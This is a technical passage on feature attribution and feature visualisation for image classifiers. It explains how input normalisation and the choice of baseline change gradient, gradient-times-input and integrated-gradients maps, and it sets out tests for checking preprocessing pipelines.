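The plain gradient map shows $\partial F/\partial u_i$ for every pixel value. A colour image has three of these derivatives per pixel, so researchers often display only the largest absolute value. The map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes, not how much each pixel contributed. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded a photograph in from a blank image and plotted the network's score for the correct class. The score rose early and then hardly changed, so at the full photograph the gradient can be small even for pixels that the network depends on.

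Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

$$u_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}$$

For a linear unit without a bias, these products add up to the activation, so each is one pixel value's share of it.

Integrated gradients (IG) compares the image with a baseline $u'$, a reference input chosen by the researcher. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

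$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (u_i - u'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u' + t(u-u')\big)}{\partial u_i}\,dt$$

The attributions add up to $F(u) - F(u')$, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with an average over a limited number of points. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces a concept's activation back to the pixels, uses 50 to 300 points and an all-black baseline.

Suppose a score depends on the value $u$ of one grey pixel, rising as $10u$ until $u = 0.6$ and then staying at 6. At $u = 0.8$, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline attributes 6 to the pixel, which is the whole rise in the score.

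### The effect of channel normalisation

Channel normalisation affects the plain gradient map in the same way as the gradient in activation maximisation. The mean drops out of the derivative, and the pixel gradient is $1/\sigma$ times the gradient with respect to the model input, or 4.37 to 4.46 times with torchvision's constants. Maps of the two gradients look almost the same after each is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1.

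Gradient maps for raw pixels and for normalised inputs can differ more when the colour channels have unequal standard deviations. Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard deviations are 0.30 for red and 0.10 for blue. One pixel has a gradient of 6 with respect to its normalised red value, and another has a gradient of 3 with respect to its normalised blue value. Dividing by the standard deviations gives raw-pixel gradients of 20 and 30, so the second pixel looks half as important as the first in the normalised map but more important in the raw-pixel map.

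Outside image processing, rescaling also changes the units. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) argues that normalised medical features no longer have units, which makes a model harder to explain. This is a nuisance, but one can convert a gradient back to the original units. The gradient with respect to normalised age is the change in the score per standard deviation of age, and dividing it by that standard deviation gives the change per year.

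For gradient times input, the standard deviation cancels out and the mean stays:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{u_i-\mu}{\sigma}\cdot\sigma\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i} = (u_i-\mu)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}$$

The method therefore measures each pixel from the mean colour in normalised coordinates and from black in display coordinates. The table shows three red values, each with a pixel gradient of 10.

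| Red value | Gradient times input, display coordinates | Gradient times input, normalised coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.85 |
| 0.485 | 4.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.15 |

A red value of 0.485 gets no attribution in normalised coordinates, however large its gradient. An ordinary image file can't store exactly 0.485, but 124 out of 255 is close enough to get almost none. A black pixel gets no attribution in display coordinates but −4.85 in normalised ones, because its red value is far below the mean and raising it would increase the score.

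How the map is displayed can make this shift more confusing. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on different kinds of network, takes absolute values and stretches every map to the range from 0 to 1. This removes a uniform rescaling, as intended, but not a change of zero point. After these steps, the black pixel has a value of 0 in display coordinates and 0.94 in normalised ones, and the absolute value hides the fact that its normalised attribution is negative.

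### Integrated gradients and the colour of zero

Integrated gradients behaves like gradient times input if the baseline is an array of zeros in both spaces. For the pixel that stops raising the score once its value reaches 0.6, moving the baseline from black to the red-channel mean of 0.485 lowers the attribution from 6 to 1.15.

Integrated gradients (IG) gives the same attributions in raw and normalised pixel space if the researcher transforms the baseline along with the image, so that $x' = P(u')$. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits IG into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. Normalisation divides the first by $\sigma$ and multiplies the second by $\sigma$. These changes cancel exactly because the straight path from baseline to image contains the same pictures in both spaces.

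Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance. In their example, a model takes temperature as an input, and the attribution should not depend on whether the temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already proved the property for a family of methods that includes the one IG is based on.

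In code, a black baseline for a torchvision network therefore has to contain each channel's lowest model input, such as −2.12 for red. An array of zeros gives a different map and raises no error. This mistake is easy to make because papers often use "zero" and "black" interchangeably. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual IG baseline as a black image, and its published code fills the default baseline with zeros, which is black only if the inputs haven't had a mean subtracted.

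Affine scale invariance covers transformations that treat each value separately, so it doesn't cover whitening, which mixes them. The linear unit from the whitening example has weights of (1, 0) on the whitened input and a pixel gradient of (1.94, −1.22). If both pixels are 1 above their means and the baseline is the mean image, the attributions are (1.94, −1.22) for the display pixels and (0.73, 0) for the whitened components. Both sets add up to about 0.73, but the first whitened component is a mixture of both pixels, so showing its attribution at the first pixel's position would be misleading.

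Per-image standardisation causes a worse problem. On the straight line from a uniform-colour baseline to a photograph, every picture is the photograph with less contrast and a different brightness. Standardisation undoes both changes, so the network receives the same input almost all the way, and the attributions from that part of the line add up to zero. The score changes only very close to the baseline, where the lower limit on the standard deviation takes effect. For a 224-pixel colour photograph with a standard deviation of 0.25 and TensorFlow's limit, that section is about 1% of the line, or three of 300 evenly spaced points.

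Sturmfels and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(u)-F(u')$ and using more points if the two differ. This comparison may expose the problem. A simpler solution is to run IG on the standardised model input, starting from zeros, because standardisation turns every uniform picture into an array of zeros.

### Two networks that behave identically

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested the dependence on zero experimentally in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 rectifier units on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Pixel values ranged from 0 for the black background to 1 for white strokes. They then built a second network from the first without further training.

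The second network receives the same images with a constant $m$ added, $x_2 = x_1 + m$. If a first-layer unit has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, its counterpart keeps the weights and has the bias

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top}m$$

The new bias cancels the shift, just as a changed bias absorbs the mean when one folds channel normalisation into the first layer. The two networks therefore have the same activations at every layer. With $m = -1$, the second network takes input values from −1 to 0. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%, and they give the same output and the same gradient for every digit.

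The plain gradient maps were therefore identical, as were those from Guided BackProp and PatternNet, which depend on the networks' weights and on learned patterns. The gradient-times-input maps differed. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.5, a white stroke pixel gets 0.5 from the first network, where white is 1, and 0 from the second, where white is 0. A background pixel gets 0 from the first and −0.5 from the second. So the first map can mark only the digit and the second only its surroundings, except that grey pixels at the edges of strokes can appear in both.

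Kindermans and colleagues then repeated the test with an $m$ that varied across pixels in a checkerboard pattern. The table gives the results for the attribution methods. Deep Taylor decomposition passes the score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among each unit's inputs relative to a reference called the root point.

| Method | Shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
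| Gradient times input | changed | changed |
| IG, baseline of zeros | changed | changed |
| IG, baseline at the data's lowest value | same | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, root at zero | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, root from PatternAttribution | same | same |

SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the image, changed whenever the method underneath it did.

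The last experiment made the maps show something that had nothing to do with the digit. To get a chosen map $s$ from gradient times input for one image, one needs $\nabla f \odot (x+m) = s$, where $\odot$ multiplies the arrays pixel by pixel. Solving for the shift gives

$$m = \frac{s}{\nabla f} - x$$

Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat as $s$ and limited $m$ to values between −0.3 and 0.3, so that the digit stayed visible. The network classified the digit as before. The explanations from gradient times input, both versions of IG and deep Taylor decomposition with its root at zero all showed a cat.

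PatternAttribution gave the same attributions after a constant shift of the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues explain that it takes its reference from the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when a constant is added. This argument is exact for the linear formula. In the version with separate patterns for positive and negative values of a neuron's weighted sum $y$, a shift by $m$ adds $m(\mathbb{E}_+[y]-\mathbb{E}[y])$ to the numerator for positive sums. The result then stays exactly the same only if one estimates the patterns on centred data or reuses those of the network with unshifted inputs.

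"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" proposes a requirement called input invariance: if a transformation of the input leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, it should leave the explanation unchanged too. When the inputs have been shifted, normalising the data to reverse the shift would satisfy this requirement, but the paper describes this as far from a systematic solution.

### The baseline as part of the question

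One can accept all of these results and still dispute the word "unreliable". In the second MNIST network, an input of zero is a white image, so IG with a baseline of zeros compares the digit with black in one network and with white in the other. There is no reason for these different comparisons to give the same map.

The checkerboard and cat shifts work the same way. In the first network's input space, the second network's zero baseline is the image $-m$, which contains a negative checkerboard or a distorted negative of the cat. The difference between the digit and this baseline contains the pattern, so the attributions do too. A baseline at the data's lowest value also fails, because a single constant can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. With black plus $m$ as the second network's baseline, IG would have given the same map for both networks whatever the shift.

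The experiment shows what happens when the reference for IG changes and nobody notices, not that IG can't cope with shifted inputs. This can easily happen in practice, and Kindermans and colleagues rightly point out that an unwanted pattern like the cat would be much harder to spot in an explanation of sound or text. The criticism is stronger against gradient times input, which has no baseline setting and always uses the zero point set by the preprocessing as its reference.

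Sturmfels and colleagues treat the baseline as a definition of a missing feature, and show that a convenient value can be a bad definition. If a medical model takes blood sugar as an input, a baseline of zero gives blood sugar no attribution for a patient whose value is zero, even though that value would be fatal. Similarly, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in an image, and a baseline of any other uniform colour gives none to pixels of that colour.

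Their examples used Inception V4. According to *Adapters Strike Back* (2024), Inception networks from the third version onward take input values from −1 to 1, so an array of zeros is mid-grey and a black baseline has to be an array of −1s. The same confusion affects general advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods with a checklist for reporting them, warns that with a zero baseline every dark pixel gets an attribution that mixes up "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". This is true if zero means the mean colour, but dark pixels get almost no attribution if zero means black.

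Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives:

- The image furthest from the photograph within the valid range gives every pixel a large difference, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy is a more natural picture of missing detail, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise can happen to match some pixels, which then get no attribution. Averaging over many noise images reduces this.
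- Training images, used many at a time as in a method called expected gradients, replace a single colour with the whole range of values that a pixel normally takes. The average needs more samples to settle.

The right baseline can depend on the purpose of the explanation and on who needs it. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of someone whose loan application was refused. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no attribution, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. In particle physics, according to *FRInGe* (2026), averaging over baselines from background events can give more meaningful attributions than a zero reference.

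None of this requires a particular coordinate system, because one can describe any of these baselines as a display image and have the program convert it with $P$.

### Later tests

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested preprocessing directly, with simulated tables of numbers instead of images. This let them know each variable's true effect. They generated outcomes as

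$$Y = \beta_0 + g(X_1)\beta_1 + \dots + g(X_{12})\beta_{12} + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and $\varepsilon$ was random noise. Each variable had its own mean and variance. They trained networks on the raw values, on values standardised separately for each variable, and on values divided by each variable's largest absolute value. They repeated every setting 200 times and measured the correlation between the attributions and the true effects on 1,000 test cases.

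The networks predicted about equally well with all three kinds of scaling, but the attributions differed. Methods that measure from zero became less accurate and less stable when the inputs were not centred, especially as the effects became more complex. Using each variable's mean as the baseline fixed this for IG and for DeepLIFT, a related method. With standardised data, most methods agreed with each other and with the true effects. The plain gradient did badly throughout, which makes sense because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. But in another simulation, where ten of the 20 variables had no effect, it was among the best at identifying which variables had any effect.

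The correlation used in this test understates the importance of the zero point. For a linear effect, measuring from zero gives $\beta x$ and measuring from the mean gives $\beta(x-\bar{x})$. These correlate perfectly, so both get the highest score, even though a case with an average value can get a large attribution from the first and gets none from the second. Koenen and Wright say that different baselines lead methods to answer different questions, and that this explains much of the disagreement other researchers had found between methods. Their variables were also independent and didn't interact, unlike neighbouring pixels.

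*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) is indirectly relevant to images. It proves that, for smooth enough models, any attribution method that satisfies a few common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder. It also cites theory and experiments in which integrated gradients and DeepLIFT behave much like gradient times input in deep rectifier networks. The dependence on the zero point is therefore unlikely to be specific to one method.

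Kim and colleagues used ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and 500 ImageNet photographs to measure the effect of the baseline. They added the highest-ranked pixels to an image and separately removed them. The score is the network's average confidence during insertion minus its average confidence during removal, so higher is better. Integrated gradients (IG) follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, while Guided IG and Spectral IG follow other paths. Guided IG starts with the pixels that have the smallest gradients, and Spectral IG brings in large structures before fine detail.

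| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary IG, changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score. Each method had a different best baseline, so the table doesn't support a general rule. It also shows why a paper needs to state which colour its "zero" baseline represents. If the "mean" baseline was the dataset's average colour, "zero" must have been a different colour, presumably black, because zero in normalised inputs is already the dataset's average. If "mean" was the photograph's own average colour, "zero" could have been either black or the dataset's average.

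*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found much smaller differences between baselines when it tested a modified version of IG by deleting pixels. Baselines of zero, a random colour and the channel means scored 0.5373, 0.5374 and 0.5369 in the first model, and their scores were also nearly the same in the second. The choice of baseline had a much larger effect on one measure of the maps' stability, which in the second model was 1.07 for zero, 2.74 for the channel means and 89.6 for a random colour (lower is better).

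Tests that remove pixels also depend on a reference value, since the program has to replace the pixels with something. In Sturmfels and colleagues' test on 1,000 images, the blurred baseline did particularly well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so part of a good score may come from matching the baseline to the fill. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) studies this influence with eleven fills, including zero, the dataset's mean colour, and two kinds of random noise. These fills look different depending on where in the pipeline the program inserts them. After torchvision's normalisation, zero and the mean colour are the same fill, and uniform noise between 0 and 1 covers only red values from 0.485 to 0.714 on the display image's 0-to-1 scale. Noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 suits normalised inputs, but about two thirds of its values would fall outside the valid range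 of a display image.

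## Recording and checking the path from optimised input to picture

If the value range is wrong, the colour channels are in the wrong order or the input is normalised twice, the program usually still runs and produces something that looks like a feature visualisation. To find such errors, a researcher has to write down what each step should do to the numbers and then test whether it does.

### The record

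The record should have a line for every transformation between the image parameters $z$ and the saved file, giving the range, channel order and constants. Printing each array's shape, minimum and maximum from the running program is safer than copying them from documentation. The table shows an example for torchvision's GoogLeNet with Lucid's Fourier coordinates.

| Step | Range afterwards | Other details to write down |
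|---|---|---|
| Draw Fourier coefficients | no limits | standard deviation, random seed |
| Scale by frequency, invert the transform, mix the colours | no limits | decay power, colour matrix |
| Apply the sigmoid | 0 to 1 | red first; height and width |
| Pad, shift, scale and rotate a copy | 0 to 1 | order, strengths, border colour, interpolation |
| Normalise the channels | red −2.12 to 2.25 | means and standard deviations |
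| Convert inside the model | −1 to 1 | multiplier and offset for each channel |
| Save the picture from the sigmoid step | whole numbers from 0 to 255 | stretching, rounding, file format |

After the sigmoid, the picture is saved to the file as it is, while the network receives a transformed and normalised copy. A record of only the steps that produce the network's copy therefore isn't enough to trace a fault in the displayed picture.

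The conversion inside the model is easy to overlook, and its constants differ between channels. Besides the red constants given earlier, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* uses a multiplier of 0.448 and an offset of −0.088 for green, and 0.45 and −0.188 for blue.

### A wrapper that takes display values

Mistakes are less likely if the normalisation is part of the model that the optimiser calls. In PyTorch, this takes a few lines:

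```python
class DisplayModel(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, net, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.net = net
        self.register_buffer("mean", torch.tensor(mean).view(1, 3, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer("std", torch.tensor(std).view(1, 3, 1, 1))

    def forward(self, u):  # u: red, green, blue, from 0 to 1
        return self.net((u - self.mean) / self.std)

model = DisplayModel(net, mean, std).eval()
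```

The wrapped model computes $F(u) = f(P(u))$, so its input gradient is the pixel gradient. PyTorch saves the constants with the weights because they are registered as buffers. The last line puts batch normalisation into evaluation mode.

The code must normalise only in the wrapper. Lucent normalises by default, so passing it a wrapped model requires `preprocess=False`. The wrapper also normalises after any padding, so a border of zeros is black. Filling the border with the channel means makes it neutral.

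### Photographs with known labels

The most precise test of a wrapper is to run one photograph through it and through the library's own pipeline with the unwrapped model. If both routes use the same resizing and cropping, their output scores should match apart from small rounding errors. A larger difference means the wrapper is wrong. If the scores match but the predictions are poor, the mistake is in something the two routes share, such as the weights or the constants.

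It is harder to judge from a few images whether the predictions are good enough. In the *Correct pre-processing for pretrained GoogLeNet* thread, for example, every variant of preprocessing gave the right dog breed. A better test measures accuracy over many labelled photographs. PyTorch stores the preprocessing function and the published accuracy alongside GoogLeNet's weights, so the constants don't need retyping. The network should get 69.778% of ImageNet's validation photographs right with its first guess and 89.530% with its first five.

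With 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, first-guess accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a slight contrast error could easily go undetected. Comparing two versions of the preprocessing on the same photographs is more sensitive, especially using the average log-probability of the correct class instead of the number of right answers.

### Finding an undocumented range

If the input range is undocumented, the training code is the best place to look. Useful clues are a division by 255 or 127.5, a subtraction of three channel means, or a function that reverses the channels. If the training code is unavailable, Lucid's *Failure Modes* page suggests finding a script that runs the model on ordinary inputs and checking how it preprocesses them. An inference script is slightly weaker evidence because its author may have guessed the range.

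The page lists four ranges that vision models use: 0 to 1, −1 to 1, 0 to 255, and −117 to 138. A researcher can try each range in both channel orders on the same labelled photographs and keep the combination with the highest average log-probability. If two combinations score almost equally well, the researcher can't tell from this test which one is correct.

Many networks also contain a record of their training range. A batch normalisation layer stores the mean and variance that its inputs had during training. Suppose that it directly follows a first convolution without a bias, as in GoogLeNet's code. If the network receives $kx+c$ instead of the correct input $x$, the convolution's outputs vary $k$ times as much as they should. On photographs like those used in training,

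$$k \approx \frac{\text{measured standard deviation}}{\text{stored standard deviation}}$$

If the stored value were 0.80, an ordinary torchvision network would give a measured value of about 0.80 with correct preprocessing, 0.18 without normalisation and 3.5 with normalisation applied twice. The ratio of measured to stored values won't be exactly 1 even with correct preprocessing, because random crops and colour changes in training also affect the stored values. A wrong zero point barely changes the ratio, but it makes the measured and stored means differ.

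### Normalisation applied twice or not at all

The clearest test is to feed the complete program a black picture and a white one and print the values that reach the first convolution. In PyTorch, a hook (a function that runs whenever a chosen layer runs) can print them without changing the model. The table shows the expected values for the red channel.

| Normalisation before the model | Ordinary torchvision network: black, white | GoogLeNet with its internal conversion: black, white |
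|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | −0.03, 0.43 |
| Once, which is correct | −2.12, 2.25 | −1, 1 |
| Twice | −11.37, 7.70 | −5.24, 3.50 |

GoogLeNet needs its input normalised outside the model as well as by its internal step, but this is easy to misunderstand. In the forum thread *Imagenet example with inception v3*, a user wrongly suggested that Inception v3 did not need the usual normalisation because the model already included it.

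The internal step can also be missing. The PyTorch code turns it on when the user asks for pretrained weights, but leaves it off by default for an empty network. Someone who builds an empty GoogLeNet and then loads the same weights from a file gets a model without this step, unless they turn it on themselves. With correctly normalised input, this model receives 2.2 times the right contrast. Reading values at the first convolution would reveal the problem, but reading them at the model's entrance wouldn't.

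When someone normalises twice with torchvision's constants, the picture that would have produced the same model input in normal use is

$$u' = \frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the red channel, a display value of 0.485 therefore reaches the network as black and 0.714 as white. If a unit responds best to ordinary contrast, the optimiser will draw its pattern within this narrow range, and the picture will look pale. Missing normalisation has the opposite effect, as with the earlier range errors. But many units respond more strongly as contrast rises, so either error can leave their pictures saturated. The values at the first convolution are therefore better evidence than the picture's appearance.

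### The gradient in display units

A finite difference measures a slope without using backpropagation. One changes the picture slightly in a direction $d$, then in the opposite direction, and compares the activations:

$$\frac{F(u+hd)-F(u-hd)}{2h} \approx \nabla_u F \cdot d$$

In the one-pixel example from the beginning, with $a = 2x$, a display value of 0.8 and $h = 0.01$, the activations are 2.48 and 2.32. The slope is $0.16/0.02 = 8$, which is the correct pixel gradient. A program that reported 2 would have computed the gradient with respect to the model input.

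On a real image, it is useful to compare the reported gradient with the finite difference for a uniform change in red, in green and in blue separately. If the reported gradient for a torchvision network is about 0.23 times the finite difference, it is the gradient with respect to the model input. A factor of 1/255 suggests that the program measures pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. If the reported gradient is zero but the finite difference isn't, the usual cause is a step that passes no gradient back, such as rounding to whole numbers.

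Changing single pixels is a better way to check per-image standardisation. In the earlier four-pixel example, a program that wrongly treated the image's mean and standard deviation as constants would compute a gradient of $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, while finite differences would give about $(5, 0, -5, 0)$.

Random transformations have to be off during the test. A large step $h$ can cross a point where a rectifier switches on or off, and the change from a very small one can disappear in rounding error. For an activation near 10 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can cause an error of about 0.000001, which is 0.5% of the measured change when the slope is 1 and $h$ is 0.0001. Repeating the test with several values of $h$, or in 64-bit arithmetic, shows whether the estimate is stable.

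A finite-difference check can't detect wrong normalisation constants. Similarly, if the program normalises twice, the finite difference and the backpropagated gradient will agree because both are computed on the same wrongly preprocessed model.

### The round-trip test

In the round-trip test, a researcher saves the displayed picture, loads it through the model's ordinary data pipeline and measures the activation again. This test covers the display branch, which the other tests leave out. Measuring the activation after every step shows where a loss occurs. The table gives an example for a 224-pixel picture optimised without pixel limits, using illustrative activations rather than measurements.

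| Picture given to the network | Activation (illustrative) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser's final array | 12.0 | |
| The same array, clipped to 0–1 | 9.0 | −3.0 from clipping |
| Clipped array, rounded to 256 levels | 8.9 | −0.1 from rounding |
| Saved PNG file, loaded without resizing | 8.9 | none |
| The same file, loaded with resizing and cropping | 6.2 | −2.7 from resizing and cropping |

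The activation to publish with this picture is 8.9, the network's response to the image the reader sees, rather than 12.0, its response to the unclipped array, which no screen can show. If clipping lowers the activation by a large amount, the optimisation should include the pixel limits.

Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/510 of the display range. In a 224-pixel colour picture where every gradient entry has magnitude 0.01, the worst combination of rounding errors would change the activation by about 3. Errors unrelated to the gradient mostly cancel and typically change it by about 0.004. A noticeable drop in activation after rounding therefore suggests that the activation depends on a pattern fainter than one grey level, which a viewer couldn't see.

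The PNG format stores pixels exactly, so saving and loading the file shouldn't change the activation. If it does, the code may be swapping red and blue or stretching the values. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can lower the activation further. Lucent's export function names the file "image.jpg" by default, so it's worth setting a PNG name before running the test.

Part of the last loss in the example comes from resizing and cropping. torchvision's usual pipeline enlarges a 224-pixel picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. This cuts off 14 pixels on each side of the original, or 23% of its area, and makes everything else 14% larger. Testing the crop and the enlargement separately would show which matters more. If the pattern fails at the larger size, the picture depends on scale, which Olah and colleagues' random transformations varied by at most 5%.

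Activations are also easier to interpret when compared with those of photographs put through the same pipeline. For example, if the optimised picture activates a unit to 8.9 and no photograph activates it above 5, the picture has pushed the unit well beyond its usual range.

### Symptoms and tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faint contrast | Normalisation applied twice, or a step size too small for the input range | Print what black and white become at the first convolution. If those values are right, try a step size ten times as large. |
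| Extreme contrast | Missing normalisation, steps that are too large, or stretching before display | Print the range before display. A narrow range points to stretching. If it is wide, check the first convolution and then try smaller steps. |
| Swapped colours | Red and blue exchanged during saving or preprocessing | Save a pure red picture. If it looks blue, the fault is in saving. If it looks red, compare the network's accuracy on photographs in both channel orders. |
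| A tint over the whole picture | Code that displays the model input without undoing the normalisation | Undo the normalisation and display the picture again. |
| Coloured or bright borders | A fixed fill colour from padding or rotation | Change the fill colour and run the optimisation again. A border caused by padding should change with it. |
| Starting noise that never disappears | Resizing that discards the noise, or a gradient that doesn't reach $z$ | Compare $z$ before and after the run. If it hasn't changed, something blocks the gradient. If it has, remove the grain from the finished picture and see whether the activation stays the same. |
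| Edges in one picture and blobs in another | A pixel gradient in one and a step mapped back from whitened coordinates in the other | Compute both from the same gradient. If they reproduce the two pictures, the difference is in the coordinates. |
| Details drawn together into clumps | A target directly after a max-pooling layer | Optimise the layer before the pooling. |

The last row comes from Lucid's page. According to that page, such pictures look vaguely nonsensical because the parts of a feature are no longer in their original arrangement. When several symptoms occur together, it helps to correct one setting at a time and keep the same random seed. Otherwise, correcting the range could hide the effect of correcting the colour order.

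### What a caption or methods section should state

To reproduce a picture, readers need:

- the network, its weights file and the library version
- the layer, the unit or direction, whether the activation comes before or after the nonlinear function, and how the objective combines positions
- the image parameters, their starting distribution and the random seed
- the preprocessing constants, value range and channel order, including any conversion inside the model
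- the optimiser, the number of steps, the step size and the array to which it applies
- every random transformation, in order, with its strength and border colour
- all penalties and pixel limits, and the space in which they apply
- any stretching for display, the picture size and the file format
- the activation of the saved picture, and how the researcher chose the published run from the others

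An architecture's name isn't enough to identify the network. PyTorch's version of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) uses a 3 × 3 filter where there should be a 5 × 5 one, a bug noted in a code comment. Channel 97 in PyTorch's version isn't necessarily the same feature as channel 97 in Lucid's.

A long list of settings can still omit the unit of the step size. For its example pictures from Inception v3, the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) lists 2,000 iterations, a learning rate of 0.4, a weight decay of 0.0001, a smoothness penalty every four iterations, a jitter of 26 pixels and random clipping. If the optimiser is Adam, a rate of 0.4 can take a display pixel from black to white in three steps, but the same change takes eleven steps in the red channel of torchvision's normalised input. The thesis reports that its pictures were broadly stable across regularisation settings, so some details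 may matter less than others, but readers need the unit of the step size to check this.

The number of steps can be a matter of taste. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used version 0.1.8 of Lucent and normally ran 512 steps, but they stopped after 6 or 32 steps for three pictures because longer runs gave similar but oversaturated results. They note that no principled rule exists for when to stop. If they had not reported the shorter runs, a reader who ran 512 steps might wrongly attribute the stronger colours to a preprocessing error.

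### Whether pictures and photographs take the same path through the network

Even if a researcher records every transformation correctly and every test passes, the picture may still reveal little about how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by comparing how generated pictures and photographs activate the layers leading up to a class score. If a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in those layers as photographs of cats do.

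They used InceptionV1 and its output units, because each of these units has a known class it should respond to. They chose ten classes at random, used Olah and colleagues' method to make ten pictures for each, and collected ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. At each layer, they compared the activations for pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether the same units tend to be the most active in both. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so they sampled the pairs.

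The raw correlations are hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs activate some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled them:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{picture, photo}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

A score of 1 means the pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the pictures resemble those photographs no more than photographs of another class do. In an invented example, if the photographs of a class had a correlation of 0.31 with the pictures, 0.30 with photographs of another class and 0.40 with one another, the score would be 0.1.

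The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Low scores in the earliest layers aren't very worrying, since a generated picture could have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are more serious, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects.

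To test whether the result arises simply because generated pictures are unusual inputs, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class within these datasets still resembled one another much more than the generated pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result, though generated pictures may be much further from ImageNet than either dataset is.

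The test covers only ten classes, one network and one visualisation method, and it does not directly assess hidden units. It also compares layers position by position, so a picture that repeats a dog's face all over the frame could score low partly because of its layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much layout affects the score. If preprocessing gives the photographs and the pictures different contrast, their activations may differ for that reason alone, so the range and round-trip tests should be run first.

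Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, so passing it wouldn't prove that a picture is a good explanation. They also built networks that behave almost normally on photographs but produce arbitrary feature visualisations.

Geirhos and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why even the best possible picture leaves much of a unit's behaviour undetermined. For example, two units might each read one grey pixel and have an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. The first stays at 0 up to mid-grey and then rises, while the second reaches 1 at mid-grey and stays there. Both units can have the same pictures, black for the lowest activation and white for the highest, but a mid-grey pixel gives 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. This is a worst case, and real units may be more predictable. In experiments that Geirhos and colleagues cite, people who saw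 feature visualisations did better than chance at picking which of two photographs strongly activated a unit, although they did better still when they saw other photographs instead.

Later work has generated images that the network processes more like photographs. *Feature Accentuation* repeated the path test with images that start from a photograph, and penalised changes to the activations in an intermediate layer. With a suitable penalty, the images were on average more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. Without the penalty, they became more like ordinary feature visualisations. This shows that an image can strongly activate a class unit without leaving the natural path. However, the penalty keeps the activations close to those of the starting photograph, so it directly causes part of the improvement.

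When the optimisation starts from a photograph, viewers may also wrongly conclude that the network detected the exaggerated feature in the original. The same method changed a photograph of an iguana considerably when it exaggerated "school bus", even though "school bus" was one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds an attribution map, scaled across many photographs, to show where the feature was present in the original.

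Görgün and colleagues found that activations for generated pictures can differ from those for photographs even near the end of the network. They plotted ResNet50's activations in its second-to-last layer for photographs and generated pictures of five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters. The pictures from Fourier coordinates were all at one point away from these clusters, while VITAL's were in the middle of the right ones. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so the distances are only a rough guide, and VITAL again had the advantage of copying statistics from photographs.

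The same comparison includes DeepInversion, an older method that raises a class score while matching feature statistics. Its pictures also fell into the right clusters, and ResNet50 classified all of them correctly, but CLIP recognised only 29.9%. Natural activations in one layer therefore don't guarantee that another model or a person can recognise the picture.

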